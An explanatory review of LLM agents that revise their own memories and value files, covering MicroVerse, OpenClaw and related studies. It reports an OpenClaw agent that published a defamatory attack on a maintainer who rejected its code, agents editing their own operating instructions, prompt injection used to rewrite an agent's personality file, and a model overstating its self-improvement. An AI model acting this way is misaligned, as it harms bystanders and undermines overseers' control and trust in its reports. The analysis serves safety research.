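Each guideline in the IBM system has a support count, the number of separate lessons that the system merged into it. The counts are a simple form of provenance, and they must add up to the original number of lessons, 290 in DeepSeek's case. An early version of the software dropped the counts without warning when it merged guidelines, and a separate bug counted some lessons twice.

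ExpeL's votes look similar but work differently. The model votes for or against each insight, and the program deletes an insight when its count reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues followed the top insight through a run on the household tasks. At first it had 28 votes and was specific advice on how to examine one object with another, such as a lamp. By the end it had 99 votes and had become advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to any task. Every edit had added a vote and the count was never reset, so most of the votes had gone to earlier versions of the advice.

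IBM's counts avoid this problem, but a guideline with a high count can still be false. One well-supported guideline was to keep loading pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. It received five items on the first page, concluded that there were no more, and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the wording by hand.

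The invented office agent's three morning timeouts could likewise give "I cannot book rooms for large groups" a support count of three. The count measures how often the agent reached a conclusion, and an agent can reach the same wrong conclusion many times. Jayaram and colleagues now think the most important part missing from their system is a signal of correctness or recency, and would not let a memory loop run unattended without one.

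## MicroVerse: agents that revise their stated values

The memories that got worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were lessons about puzzles, shopping and household tasks. In MicroVerse, a simulation that a large team of researchers released in August 2026, each agent has a written profile of its own values and moral limits, which it can rewrite after rereading its memories. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

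The researchers wanted to measure whether agents stay in character under sustained pressure, which in MicroVerse comes from thirst. The 25 agents live on a 50-by-50 desert grid, and each can see only two cells in every direction. Each agent uses 1, 2 or 3 units of water per turn, or tick, to stay alive, depending on the experimental condition, and dies permanently if it runs out. The population therefore needs 25, 50 or 75 units per tick, plus whatever it uses by acting and crossing dry terrain. A machine at the centre of the map, the Atmospheric Siphon, produces about 37 units per tick, which agents can collect only if they are on or next to its cell.

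On each tick, an agent takes one action. It can move, wait, collect a resource, loot a cell, talk, trade, attack a neighbour for its water, or signal whether it is friendly. The program never checks whether agents tell each other the truth.

### A fixed profile and an editable copy

The researchers wrote a profile for each agent, with a backstory, core values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Veyra, a medic, will not refuse aid to the dying. Skarn, a raider, believes that the strong eat, though he will not torture anyone. Mire, another ruthless character, starts with no moral boundaries.

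The program keeps two copies of each agent's profile, an "original self" that the agent can never change and a "current self" that starts out identical but that the agent can revise. The prompt shows both copies on every tick, so an agent cannot lose its values by forgetting them, and any change has to be a deliberate edit. Eko, the agent on the simulated island, also had a persona file, with lines such as "You get bored easily", but Cloos and colleagues told it not to modify the file.

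A revision in MicroVerse can affect behaviour more directly than a reflection could in Smallville, because every prompt includes the agent's whole current profile. Every prompt also includes the original profile, so an agent that has changed its values still reads the old ones alongside the new.

### How many memories trigger a reflection

Agents write their own memories, at most one per tick, and rate the importance of each from 1 to 10. On the scale in the prompt, an empty cell rates 1, a trade offer 5, witnessing a death 9, and betraying or upholding a value central to the agent 10. As in Smallville, the program keeps a running total and starts a reflection when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers used a threshold of 60 in their first study and compared 40, 80 and 150 in their second.

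If an agent gave all its memories the same rating, it would need this many to reach each threshold:

| Rating of every memory | Threshold 40 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The runs in the second study lasted only 40 ticks. An agent that stayed alive throughout and recorded something on every tick would need an average rating of 1 to reach the lowest threshold and 3.75 to reach the highest.

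Once the total is high enough, the program shows the model both profiles and a selection of the agent's most important memories. It then prompts the model to draw general conclusions and decide whether to change the current profile. Deaths, broken promises and tests of an agent's values get the top ratings on the scale, so the selection probably contains many of these, and the agent is likely to draw conclusions about its values.

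### How the researchers counted changes

In the threshold study, the program saved profiles every five ticks and took a final snapshot of every agent, dead or alive, which produced 452 records. If it had saved a profile only when an agent revised it, a lower threshold would have produced more records as well as more revisions, and agents that never revised anything would have been missing from the data.

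The researchers measured drift by counting the lines each agent had added to or removed from its original moral boundaries. To avoid counting a reworded boundary as one removal and one addition, they treated two lines as versions of the same boundary if both the words and their order were similar enough. For the words, they used a cutoff of 0.8 on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two lines share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lines combined.

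One of the original boundaries was "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me". When the agent changed "kill" to "kill or harm", the two versions shared 11 of 13 words, a similarity of 0.85, so the researchers counted them as one modified boundary. "I will not betray someone who trusted me" and "I will not lie to someone who trusted me" share only 7 of 10 words, a similarity of 0.70, so they count as separate boundaries, which seems right. But the method misses paraphrases that use different words. An agent that replaced "I will not steal water" with "I take only what is mine" would appear to have dropped one boundary and adopted another.

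A program then sorted the added and removed lines by keyword into three categories: constraints that protect others, rejections of commitment or of a stable identity, and everything else, including statements about the agent itself. Words such as "harm" and "vulnerable" usually put a line in the first category. The program checked for phrases such as "deceive myself" first, so that "I will not deceive myself about the harm I do" would count as a statement about the agent. One person corrected the results by hand because the keywords are crude. For example, the program would classify "I will not abandon a good well" as a constraint that protects others because it contains "abandon a".

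The count also gives every change the same weight. A cosmetic addition counts as much as one that reverses a central commitment.

### Self-deception and the water trader

The first study was a pilot of nine runs, three at each water cost, lasting up to 300 ticks. The agents added 111 boundaries, and 27 of them (24%) were about self-deception, the largest group. The prompts never mention self-deception. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after the runs, and nobody has repeated the analysis independently.

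The paper describes one agent in detail, a water trader named Hale who made a fortune by selling at extortionate prices in the dry season. His profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity", and his one moral boundary is that he will not seize by force what he can sell. In six of the nine pilot runs, he died before he could reflect. In one of the other three, he revised his profile five times.

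Over the five revisions, Hale began to distinguish a change in his activities from a change in his conduct. He resolved to admit when he failed to keep his boundaries, and wrote that he had failed through "reorganization" rather than by clear choice. In a later reflection, he used the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. His final profile described him as "capable of self-deception" and as learning to tell reorganization from actual change.

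Hale never completed a trade in that run, so his self-criticism has some support in the log. But trading in MicroVerse is hard for any agent. The two agents must be on adjacent cells and name each other on the same tick, with terms that match exactly, and the messages they use to agree on those terms arrive a tick late. An agent could fail to trade for a whole run without deceiving itself, and Hale may have blamed his character for a difficulty that came from the rules of the simulation. The action log could help settle this by showing whether he approached other agents or only wandered, but the researchers have not yet linked revisions to actions.

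The researchers also expected ruthless characters to add constraints protecting others more often than helpful characters added antisocial ones. They report detailed boundary counts for one random seed. In that seed's run with the lowest water cost, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries overall. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and classified the remaining lines, the net gain in constraints protecting others was only one. Mire added five boundaries, one of which protected others.

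Deaths make the two groups hard to compare. With that seed, three agents survived the run with the lowest water cost, and none survived the other two runs. Across the pilot, Mire, a ruthless character, survived four of nine runs, while the helpful characters survived about 5% of the time. An agent that dies early never reflects, so helpful agents may have had fewer chances to add cruel boundaries than ruthless agents had to add kind ones. If so, the expected pattern could appear even if both groups were equally inclined to change. However, the other ruthless characters may not have lived as long as Mire.

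### Three thresholds and eight revised profiles

The second study ran the same 25 characters once at each threshold, with these results:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average tick of first revision | Net change in constraints protecting others, ruthless group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

The deeply helpful group had no net change at any threshold.

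A higher threshold led to fewer and later revisions, as expected. It also selected for agents that collected points faster. To reach 150 points by tick 35, the last agent needed at least 4.3 points per tick, about twice the rate needed to reach 40 points by tick 18.6. That agent must have had more eventful experiences or given its memories higher ratings.

In their abstract, the researchers call the system "threshold-robust" and claim that lower thresholds preserve the direction of drift. The data are far too limited to support this. Only eight of the 75 agent histories contain a revised profile. Two thresholds produced the same small gain, and the third produced no change to compare with it. With one seed per threshold, the researchers cannot tell how much the results would vary by chance, and few agents had time to reach 150 in 40 ticks. The researchers are more careful in their discussion,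 where they concede that the content of the revisions might still depend on the threshold.

A higher threshold might lead to better-supported changes in a profile, because more has usually happened before the model reflects. Larger batches improved the puzzle lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Testing whether the same holds for profiles would take many more runs, and longer ones.

### Experience, prompt or training

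The agents may have changed their profiles because of what happened to them. Hale's revisions mention his searching, which suggests that his memories influenced at least the wording. But a model can mention recent events in a revision it would have made without them.

The prompt could also have produced the changes. Each agent reads at the start that it may come to see things differently, and the prompt ends with an instruction to "become whoever you become". The reflection message then shows the old and new profiles together and brings up the possibility of change. This invites a story of moral growth, and a struggle to survive in a desert is a familiar setting for one. But the same message also states that most reflections change nothing and that this is expected. The prompt therefore better explains why agents considered a revision than why so many wrote about self-deception.

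A third possibility is that training pulled the characters towards the model's usual behaviour. Developers train models like Haiku to be helpful and harmless, which conflicts with a ruthless profile. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. The models did steadily worse as the characters became less moral, and they struggled most with traits such as "Deceitful" and "Manipulative". Models with strong safety training did particularly badly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews research on similar changes in long conversations, including an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

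The MicroVerse researchers acknowledge all three explanations and propose controls that could help separate them, but have not yet run any.

| Control | What it would remove | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned persona | The written character | If agents add the same boundaries anyway, the assigned characters did not produce them |
| Original profile hidden during reflection | The comparison of old and new selves | If revisions become rare, the comparison was encouraging them |
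| Plenty of water | The struggle to survive | If revisions are just as common, hardship did not cause them |

The control without a persona matters most for the ruthless characters. When Mire adds a rule that protects others, he could be learning from experience, or the model could be dropping a role it plays badly. An agent with no assigned character has no role to drop. If it wrote the same protective rules, they would be more likely to come from the model's training than from a change in a ruthless character's values. If it wrote only survival tips, the training explanation would look weaker. The control would not be enough on its own, because the agent would still live in the same desert and read the same invitation to change.

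### What models write when they start with nothing

An experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes close to the missing control. It gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and tools for rewriting it. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Each model did this three times under an instruction that assigned no goal, three times under an instruction to become happier, and three times under an instruction to become better. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Haiku 4.5.

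When given no goal, the models wrote 134 prompts. None contained the words related to domination, manipulation or power-seeking that Stroganov searched for. On average, 91% of the prompts in a run used words related to helpfulness, and 63% used words related to honesty or truth. Across all three instructions, every model embraced clarity, curiosity and honesty in at least five of its nine runs, usually from the first version on.

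Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without the rewriting loop. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to those of any other model. When asked directly, the models had no experience in the desert to learn from, so their training is the most likely source of the values they wrote down.

Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly asked whether it was improving things "or rearranging deck chairs", much as Hale, also played by a Claude model, worried about mistaking reorganisation for change. Statements acknowledging uncertainty were common in the prompts of both Claude models and GPT-5.1, and rare in those of the other three models. MicroVerse's many boundaries about self-deception may therefore partly reflect a habit of Claude models, although similar wording is only weak evidence of this.

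The instructions also mattered. The models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs without an assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when told to create a better version of themselves. When the goal was to become happier, GPT-4o's prompts eventually stopped mentioning that it was an AI. The question in MicroVerse's reflection message could plausibly affect how often agents revise their profiles and what they write. Stroganov's models had only their own tests and notes to reread, so the experiment cannot show what a longer history would add.

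### Do revised values change behaviour?

MicroVerse measured changes in text. Stroganov tested whether new text changed a model's answers by taking questions the models had used in their own tests and generating one answer to each with the old prompt and one with the new. The model that had written the prompts then judged which answer was better, without knowing which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

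GPT-4o could not reliably tell its old and new answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. In one revision, it claimed a "remarkable evolution" after mostly replacing adjectives and section labels. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the answer from its new prompt in 7 of 10 comparisons, but most of the cases where Claude models preferred the new answer involved their first version, when the old prompt was empty. The samples are small, and a judge that could not rank two answers might have overlooked real differences between them.

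Stated values can affect what an agent does, at least in programming. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. Some agents got a statement about openness, which told them to prefer bold changes over safe ones, and others got an opposing statement about conservation. On one programming contest problem, all ten agents with the openness statement scored higher than all ten with the conservation statement. The two groups also used different algorithms.

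In those runs, the program restored the original values before every session. When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values on the same problem, the differences in score between groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Agents that started with openness did worse than they had with fixed values, and those that started with conservation did better. Most revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents seem to have filled their values with lessons about the work, which suggests that experience can overwrite an assigned character. But these were values about how to write a program, and the researchers tested self-revision on only one problem.

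The result may not apply to the model in MicroVerse. With fixed values, openness still had an advantage over conservation when Liang and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet, but not with Claude Haiku. Haiku hardly improved the program with either statement, which left little room for a difference. Still, a new boundary in a Haiku agent's profile may have little effect on its behavior. One test would be to present the original and revised Hale with the same thirsty stranger and compare the prices they ask for water.

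## OpenClaw: self-description files in deployed agents

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model of the user's choice to chat apps, tools and a memory made of text files. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. Its agents have an editable self-description and can send email, run commands and post on public websites. The values they adopt can therefore affect people, whereas a MicroVerse agent's values affected only other simulated characters. Many OpenClaw agents also post on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents.

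### The files and when the model gets them

Each OpenClaw agent has a workspace, a folder of plain-text files on the machine that runs it. The documentation page *Agent workspace* lists all of these files. Four kinds of file hold most of the agent's records about itself and its past.

| File | Contents | When the model gets it | What leads to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Character, tone and limits | Every normal session | An edit by the user, or by the agent at its own or the user's initiative |
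| IDENTITY.md | Name, "vibe" and emoji | Every normal session | The first conversation with the user |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term memories | Private sessions with the user only | A review of the daily notes |
| Daily notes | What happened each day | At first today's and yesterday's in every session; by July 2026, mostly when the agent searches for them | New events, or a request to remember something |

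The daily notes are episodic records. SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md make up the self-description, and MEMORY.md adds what the agent has learned. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, such as when to ask permission.

An OpenClaw agent's first self-description comes before any records of its actions. OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, a script for the agent's first run, has it open with "Hey. I just came online. Who am I? Who are you?" The agent and the user then decide on the agent's name, nature and manner together. SOUL.md starts as the same default text for everyone.

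According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, helper agents that the main agent starts for a subtask receive AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools, but neither SOUL.md nor MEMORY.md. They therefore don't see a limit written only in SOUL.md. The program also withholds MEMORY.md in group chats so that the agent can't leak private information from it. If an agent had written in MEMORY.md that it tends to misjudge the tone of group chats, it wouldn't see that note while taking part in one.

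The agent can edit all of these files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The paper notes that an agent can change even its own operating instructions during a conversation.

### Reviewing the log and editing the soul

MEMORY.md changes through a reflection loop much like those in earlier systems. The program wakes the agent at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, for a check-in called a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026), the default operating rules from January, told the agent to use a heartbeat every few days to do the following:

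1. Read through the recent daily notes.
2. Pick out events, lessons and insights worth keeping.
3. Add them to MEMORY.md in condensed form.
4. Remove entries that are out of date.

The program also prompts the agent to save important information before it compresses a long conversation.

In January, MEMORY.md was meant to hold "thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned" as well as events. The OpenClaw rules of July 2026 kept that wording. A later version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* leaves out thoughts and opinions and describes MEMORY.md as a place for lasting facts and decisions. Facts about the user go into a separate file. An agent now has less room to describe its own character in MEMORY.md, though "I misread rotated invoices" would still count as a lesson.

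SOUL.md instead leaves changes to the agent. Its default text ends, "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." There is no schedule for updates, no step in which the agent rereads its log, and no requirement to name the records behind a change. The agent might rewrite its character after one heated exchange, or never. A MicroVerse agent had its original profile next to the revised one in every prompt, but an OpenClaw agent gets only the current version. The file's only safeguard is a rule to tell the user about any change.

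The user can also have the agent rewrite SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* supplies a message, the "Molty prompt", for users to paste into a chat. It tells the agent to rewrite the file with stronger opinions, less hedging, more humour and some swearing. The agent makes the edit, but the user asked for it and dictated most of the content. Someone who later opened the file could not tell this edit from one the agent had made unasked.

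### What nightly consolidation may write

OpenClaw has since automated part of the review. A background process called dreaming runs at 3 a.m. and moves material from recent notes and conversations into MEMORY.md. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described it as off by default. A later edition of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* has it on by default and describes three phases. The first sorts recent material and removes duplicates, the second looks for recurring themes, and the third decides what to keep. That decision starts with a score:

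score = 0.30 · relevance + 0.24 · frequency + 0.15 · query diversity + 0.15 · recency + 0.10 · consolidation + 0.06 · conceptual richness

Relevance is how well the entry has matched the searches that retrieved it. Frequency is how often it has come up, and query diversity is how many different searches found it. Consolidation means recurrence over several days, and conceptual richness is the density of topic tags. The first two phases can raise the score slightly. An entry must also meet minimums for score, retrievals and different searches.

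Suppose the invented office agent from earlier has two entries in its daily notes, and each signal runs from 0 to 1. The agent retrieves "I cannot book rooms for large groups" whenever someone needs a room, but it has hardly ever retrieved the record of Wednesday's successful booking.

| Signal | "I cannot book rooms for large groups" | "Booked a room for 4 on Wednesday afternoon" |
|---|---|---|
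| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Frequency | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Query diversity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Recency | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Consolidation | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Conceptual richness | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The doubtful belief scores more than twice as high as the record that might have cast doubt on it. Most of the six signals measure use, and none depends on whether an entry is true.

OpenClaw also strips retrieved memories out of conversation transcripts before it processes them, so that an old memory can't return as fresh evidence for itself. It discards candidate entries from sources it doesn't trust, and gives each entry it adds a reference to the lines it came from. The model may only choose whether to add, merge or replace entries. The program then assembles the text from the sourced entries and leaves the others unchanged.

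This last restriction addresses the main weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in their puzzle experiments, where memory did worst when the model could reword old lessons. The model can still merge the wrong entries. The program rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries, but the limit applies to each rewrite separately. A file of 40 entries that gains no new ones could therefore shrink to 14 in four nights (40, 30, 23, 18, 14). Someone who notices such losses can reverse them using a saved copy of the previous version.

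Dreaming promotes material only to MEMORY.md. It also writes a narrative diary, which the program does not use as a source for long-term memories. OpenClaw describes no route from MEMORY.md or the diary into SOUL.md, the file that defines the agent's character. A statement about the agent's abilities could pass from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, but any change to SOUL.md has to come from the user or from a deliberate edit by the agent.

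Hermes Agent, a competing product, divides its files in a similar way. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* assigns "who the agent is" to SOUL.md and what it has learned to MEMORY.md, which it describes the agent maintaining itself. The program loads the memory only at the start of a session, so a conclusion the agent saves partway through doesn't appear in its prompt until the next session. This gives a hasty entry less chance to affect the work that led to it. The IBM memory system that Jayaram and colleagues described stores only guidelines for tasks. These are only three products, but in each of them routine updates cover what the agent has learned and not its character.

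### The rejected contribution and the attack

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the change as a minor speed improvement, made in response to an issue labelled as suitable for a first contribution. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that he did so because the issue was open only to human contributors.

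The agent replied with a link to a post on its blog. The post, about 1,100 words long, attacked Shambaugh by name, accused him of prejudice and contained factual errors. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The code request, the attack and the apology all happened during a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity.

The person who ran the agent then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduced parts of their account, along with the agent's SOUL.md, in his fourth post about the case, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

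The operator said they told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and blog often about its work, and after that mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they responded to the backlash only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is apparently missing a "not". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

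### Who wrote Rathbun's SOUL.md

The released file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and contains rules such as "Don't stand down", "Have strong opinions" and "Champion Free Speech", along with a rule against being an asshole. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone.

It would be easy to conclude that the agent edited itself into an aggressive character and then acted on it. The evidence doesn't establish this. Some of the lines match other texts, and others contain clues to who wrote them:

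| In Rathbun's file | Closest known text | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're important." | The default has "You're becoming someone" | An edit of the default, by the operator or the agent |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | None | Probably a person, given the spelling |
| Rules on brevity, humour and swearing | Nearly identical in the Molty prompt | Possibly the agent, at the operator's request |
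| "Don't stand down" | None | Unknown; the operator doesn't know when it appeared |
| "Champion Free Speech" | None | The operator doesn't know when it appeared, but "ammendment" suggests a person |
| The invitation to update the file | Identical in the default | The default |

The match with the Molty prompt is close. In the guide, the user tells the agent, "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which is how an agent might rephrase a user's order in its own voice. But this copy of the guide is from May 2026, and it isn't clear that the prompt existed in February. Both texts could also have drawn on an earlier one.

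Shambaugh counts the file's many lines in a typical AI style as a sign that the agent wrote them on its own initiative. If the operator did paste in the prompt, this argument for self-editing would be weaker, because the lines might have come from the prompt instead.

Rathbun's file also contains the default rule about telling the user, and Shambaugh treats it as evidence against self-editing, since the operator should have heard about any change. That inference holds only if the agent obeyed the rule and an inattentive operator read the message. The agent's own testimony doesn't settle the question, since in a later post it wrote of its SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An OpenClaw agent knows its past only from its files, so it couldn't tell whether it had edited SOUL.md unless it had logged the edits.

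On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and the possibility that the agent gradually made its own file combative. He does not divide the 75% between these and thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. He also warns that the operator cannot be verified and might have invented the whole document.

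A dated history of SOUL.md could show whether "Don't stand down" appeared after a message from the operator or after a night of unsupervised work. OpenClaw advises users to keep the workspace under version control, which saves every change and would also let them restore an earlier version of the file. Shambaugh had no logs except the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code.

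Even with a complete history, somebody would have to rerun the rejection many times, using the same models with and without the combative lines, to find out whether the file caused the attack. The operator's other instructions may have mattered as much. The January default AGENTS.md included an instruction to ask before publishing anything, and the default SOUL.md of April 2026 contained the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Rathbun's SOUL.md has no such rule, and the operator kept telling Rathbun not to ask.

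Shapira and colleagues found that their agents, running on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, rarely took the initiative and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. This suggests that much of Rathbun's independence came from how its operator set it up. Rathbun could still have carried out the attack unsupervised, because it had scheduled reminders and a standing order to blog.

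### Withholding write permission

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) treated the case as an example of personality drift. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, they ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and let none of them edit SOUL.md, to prevent similar drift. They cite Shambaugh's first post, but his fourth leaves open whether any drift took place. The precaution still makes sense, because if an agent rewrote its personality partway through, the experiment would no longer test the one it was given.

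One agent had the default setup. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md (the personality file), four only in the underlying model, and four only in AGENTS.md. Changing SOUL.md had a large effect on style. Explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, while Oracle, which had instructions to speak rarely, averaged nine. Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent.

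Han and colleagues found that prompting a model to be agreeable changed its answers about itself but not its sycophancy. Wilson and colleagues mostly measured habits that the files directly prescribed, such as length and disagreement, where an effect is easier to get. They also tested only one agent per personality. The message that started every session told these agents to follow their SOUL.md, while agents in the other two groups got different messages, so the study isn't a fair test of whether the personality file or the choice of model matters more. It also provides no evidence about self-editing, which Wilson and colleagues leave to future work.

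Prompt injection is a stronger reason to withhold write permission. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a post. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a study of agents' posts on Moltbook, points out that an attacker can use it to make an agent with write access edit its SOUL.md. An ordinary injection might affect one task, but an edit to SOUL.md would enter the prompt in every later session. Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, though nothing shows that a post there changed its file.

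Asking the agent to leave the file unedited or to report its edits gives much weaker protection than removing its write access. OpenClaw describes the safety instructions in its own prompt as advisory and recommends tool restrictions for limits that have to hold. The rule about telling the user is also only text, which an agent with write access could delete.

Locking SOUL.md also doesn't stop an agent from writing instructions to itself in other files. The default rules tell the agent to record its lessons in AGENTS.md, which the program loads in every session and passes on to helper agents. An agent that couldn't write "Don't stand down" in SOUL.md could put the same advice in AGENTS.md as a lesson about dealing with reviewers. Wilson and colleagues kept AGENTS.md fixed as well, but a working assistant that could change neither file would have fewer ways to learn from its mistakes.

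Denying the agent write permission also preserves whatever the file already contains. If Rathbun's operator wrote the combative lines, this restriction would have kept them in place.

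## Restoring an old self-description while keeping the memories

If an agent's self-description has changed for the worse, an OpenClaw user with a saved copy of SOUL.md could restore the old text in seconds. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that this may not be enough, because the agent still has the memories it gathered under the changed description, and they may keep pushing its behaviour in the same direction. In a small experiment, Tallam restored an agent's old description and found that much of the changed behaviour remained, though it is less clear that the changed description had caused it.

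### The five layers

Tallam divides a long-running agent into five layers that can change.

| Layer | Contents | How easily people can inspect it | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Basic knowledge and abilities | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| Post-training | Trained habits, such as refusing some requests | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | The self-description | Easily | 0.02 |
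| Memory | Stored records and lessons | Partly, since the text is readable but its influence is not | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | Training based on the agent's own behaviour while in use | Hardly at all | 0.90 |

Governance load is a rough score for how hard a layer is to oversee. It depends on how often the layer changes (μ), how strongly it affects later behaviour (c), how easy it is to reverse (r) and how easy it is to observe (o):

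g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Tallam's values give memory a score of 0.70 · 0.80 · 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. The self-description changes more often but scores only 0.02, because people can read it and undo the changes. Tallam chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

The layers also affect each other. A self-description influences what the agent does and stores, and the stored memories influence what it does later. Tallam calls this a ratchet, because restoring the old description has less effect once the new one has shaped the agent's memory. The experiment tests whether behaviour returns to normal after the old description is restored, but not whether restoring it later works less well.

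### A careful agent becomes decisive

Tallam wrote two self-descriptions. The careful one told the agent to be thorough and open about what it did not know, and to prefer clarifying questions and explicit trade-offs when the stakes were meaningful. The decisive one told it to be "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and to keep caveats to a minimum. The experiment had four conditions:

- Control: the careful description and no memories.
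- Edit only: the decisive description and no memories.
- Edit and memory: the decisive description, plus memories gathered under it.
- Restored: the careful description again, with those memories still in place.

The memories came from five prompts in which a user asked for speed and confidence. In one, the user said the team hated long analysis. In another, the user asked the agent to remember that speed and momentum mattered more than completeness in a first response. The program then decided whether to store each exchange.

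GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, played the agent in all four conditions. It gave advice on five tasks in which acting too fast could be costly:

1. Whether to roll out a security patch when monitoring data is incomplete and earlier emergency patches have broken a large customer's system.
2. What to do about an odd payment request that is too small to trigger a manual check.
3. What to tell a customer about a possible data breach of unknown extent.
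4. Whether to approve a contract with one vague clause before the quarter ends.
5. Whether to release a software fix after only a quick test.

The larger GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. "Decisive style" in the table is Tallam's "treatment trait", which is how much an answer reflects the decisive description. The last row shows how well the answer fits whichever description is in the prompt.

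| Scale | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action bias | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Fit with current description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

The restored agent had its careful self-description back but still answered more like the decisive agent. Tallam connects this to a distinction that *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes between all the parts of an identity being present and those parts jointly governing what the agent does.

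### The hysteresis ratio

In physics, hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. An iron bar, for example, can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone. Tallam's hysteresis ratio measures how much of a change in behaviour remains after the restoration:

H = (restored − control) / (edit and memory − control)

A ratio of 0 means that the old behaviour has fully returned, and 1 means that restoring the description made no difference. For decisive style,

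H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam reports the ratio only for this scale, but the same arithmetic works for three others in the table:

- Action bias: (5.2 − 3.0) / (6.4 − 3.0) = 0.65
- Thoroughness: (4.0 − 7.0) / (3.8 − 7.0) = 0.94
- Awareness of uncertainty: (4.0 − 7.0) / (3.8 − 7.0) = 0.94

Restoring the description therefore undid about a third of the shift towards action but almost none of the loss of thoroughness.

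These ratios are less precise than they look. Each score is an average over five tasks, so changing the judge's rating of one restored answer by one point would move the 0.68 by 0.04. The decisive agents also scored the maximum of 7.0 for decisive style both with and without memories. If the memories made the agent more decisive, the scale could not show it, and 0.68 would be too high.

The judge also saw the current self-description alongside each answer, which may have influenced its ratings. It did not see the user's requests for speed, so a short, confident answer to a user who had asked for one would look like a failure to follow the careful description.

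### An older self or the user's wishes?

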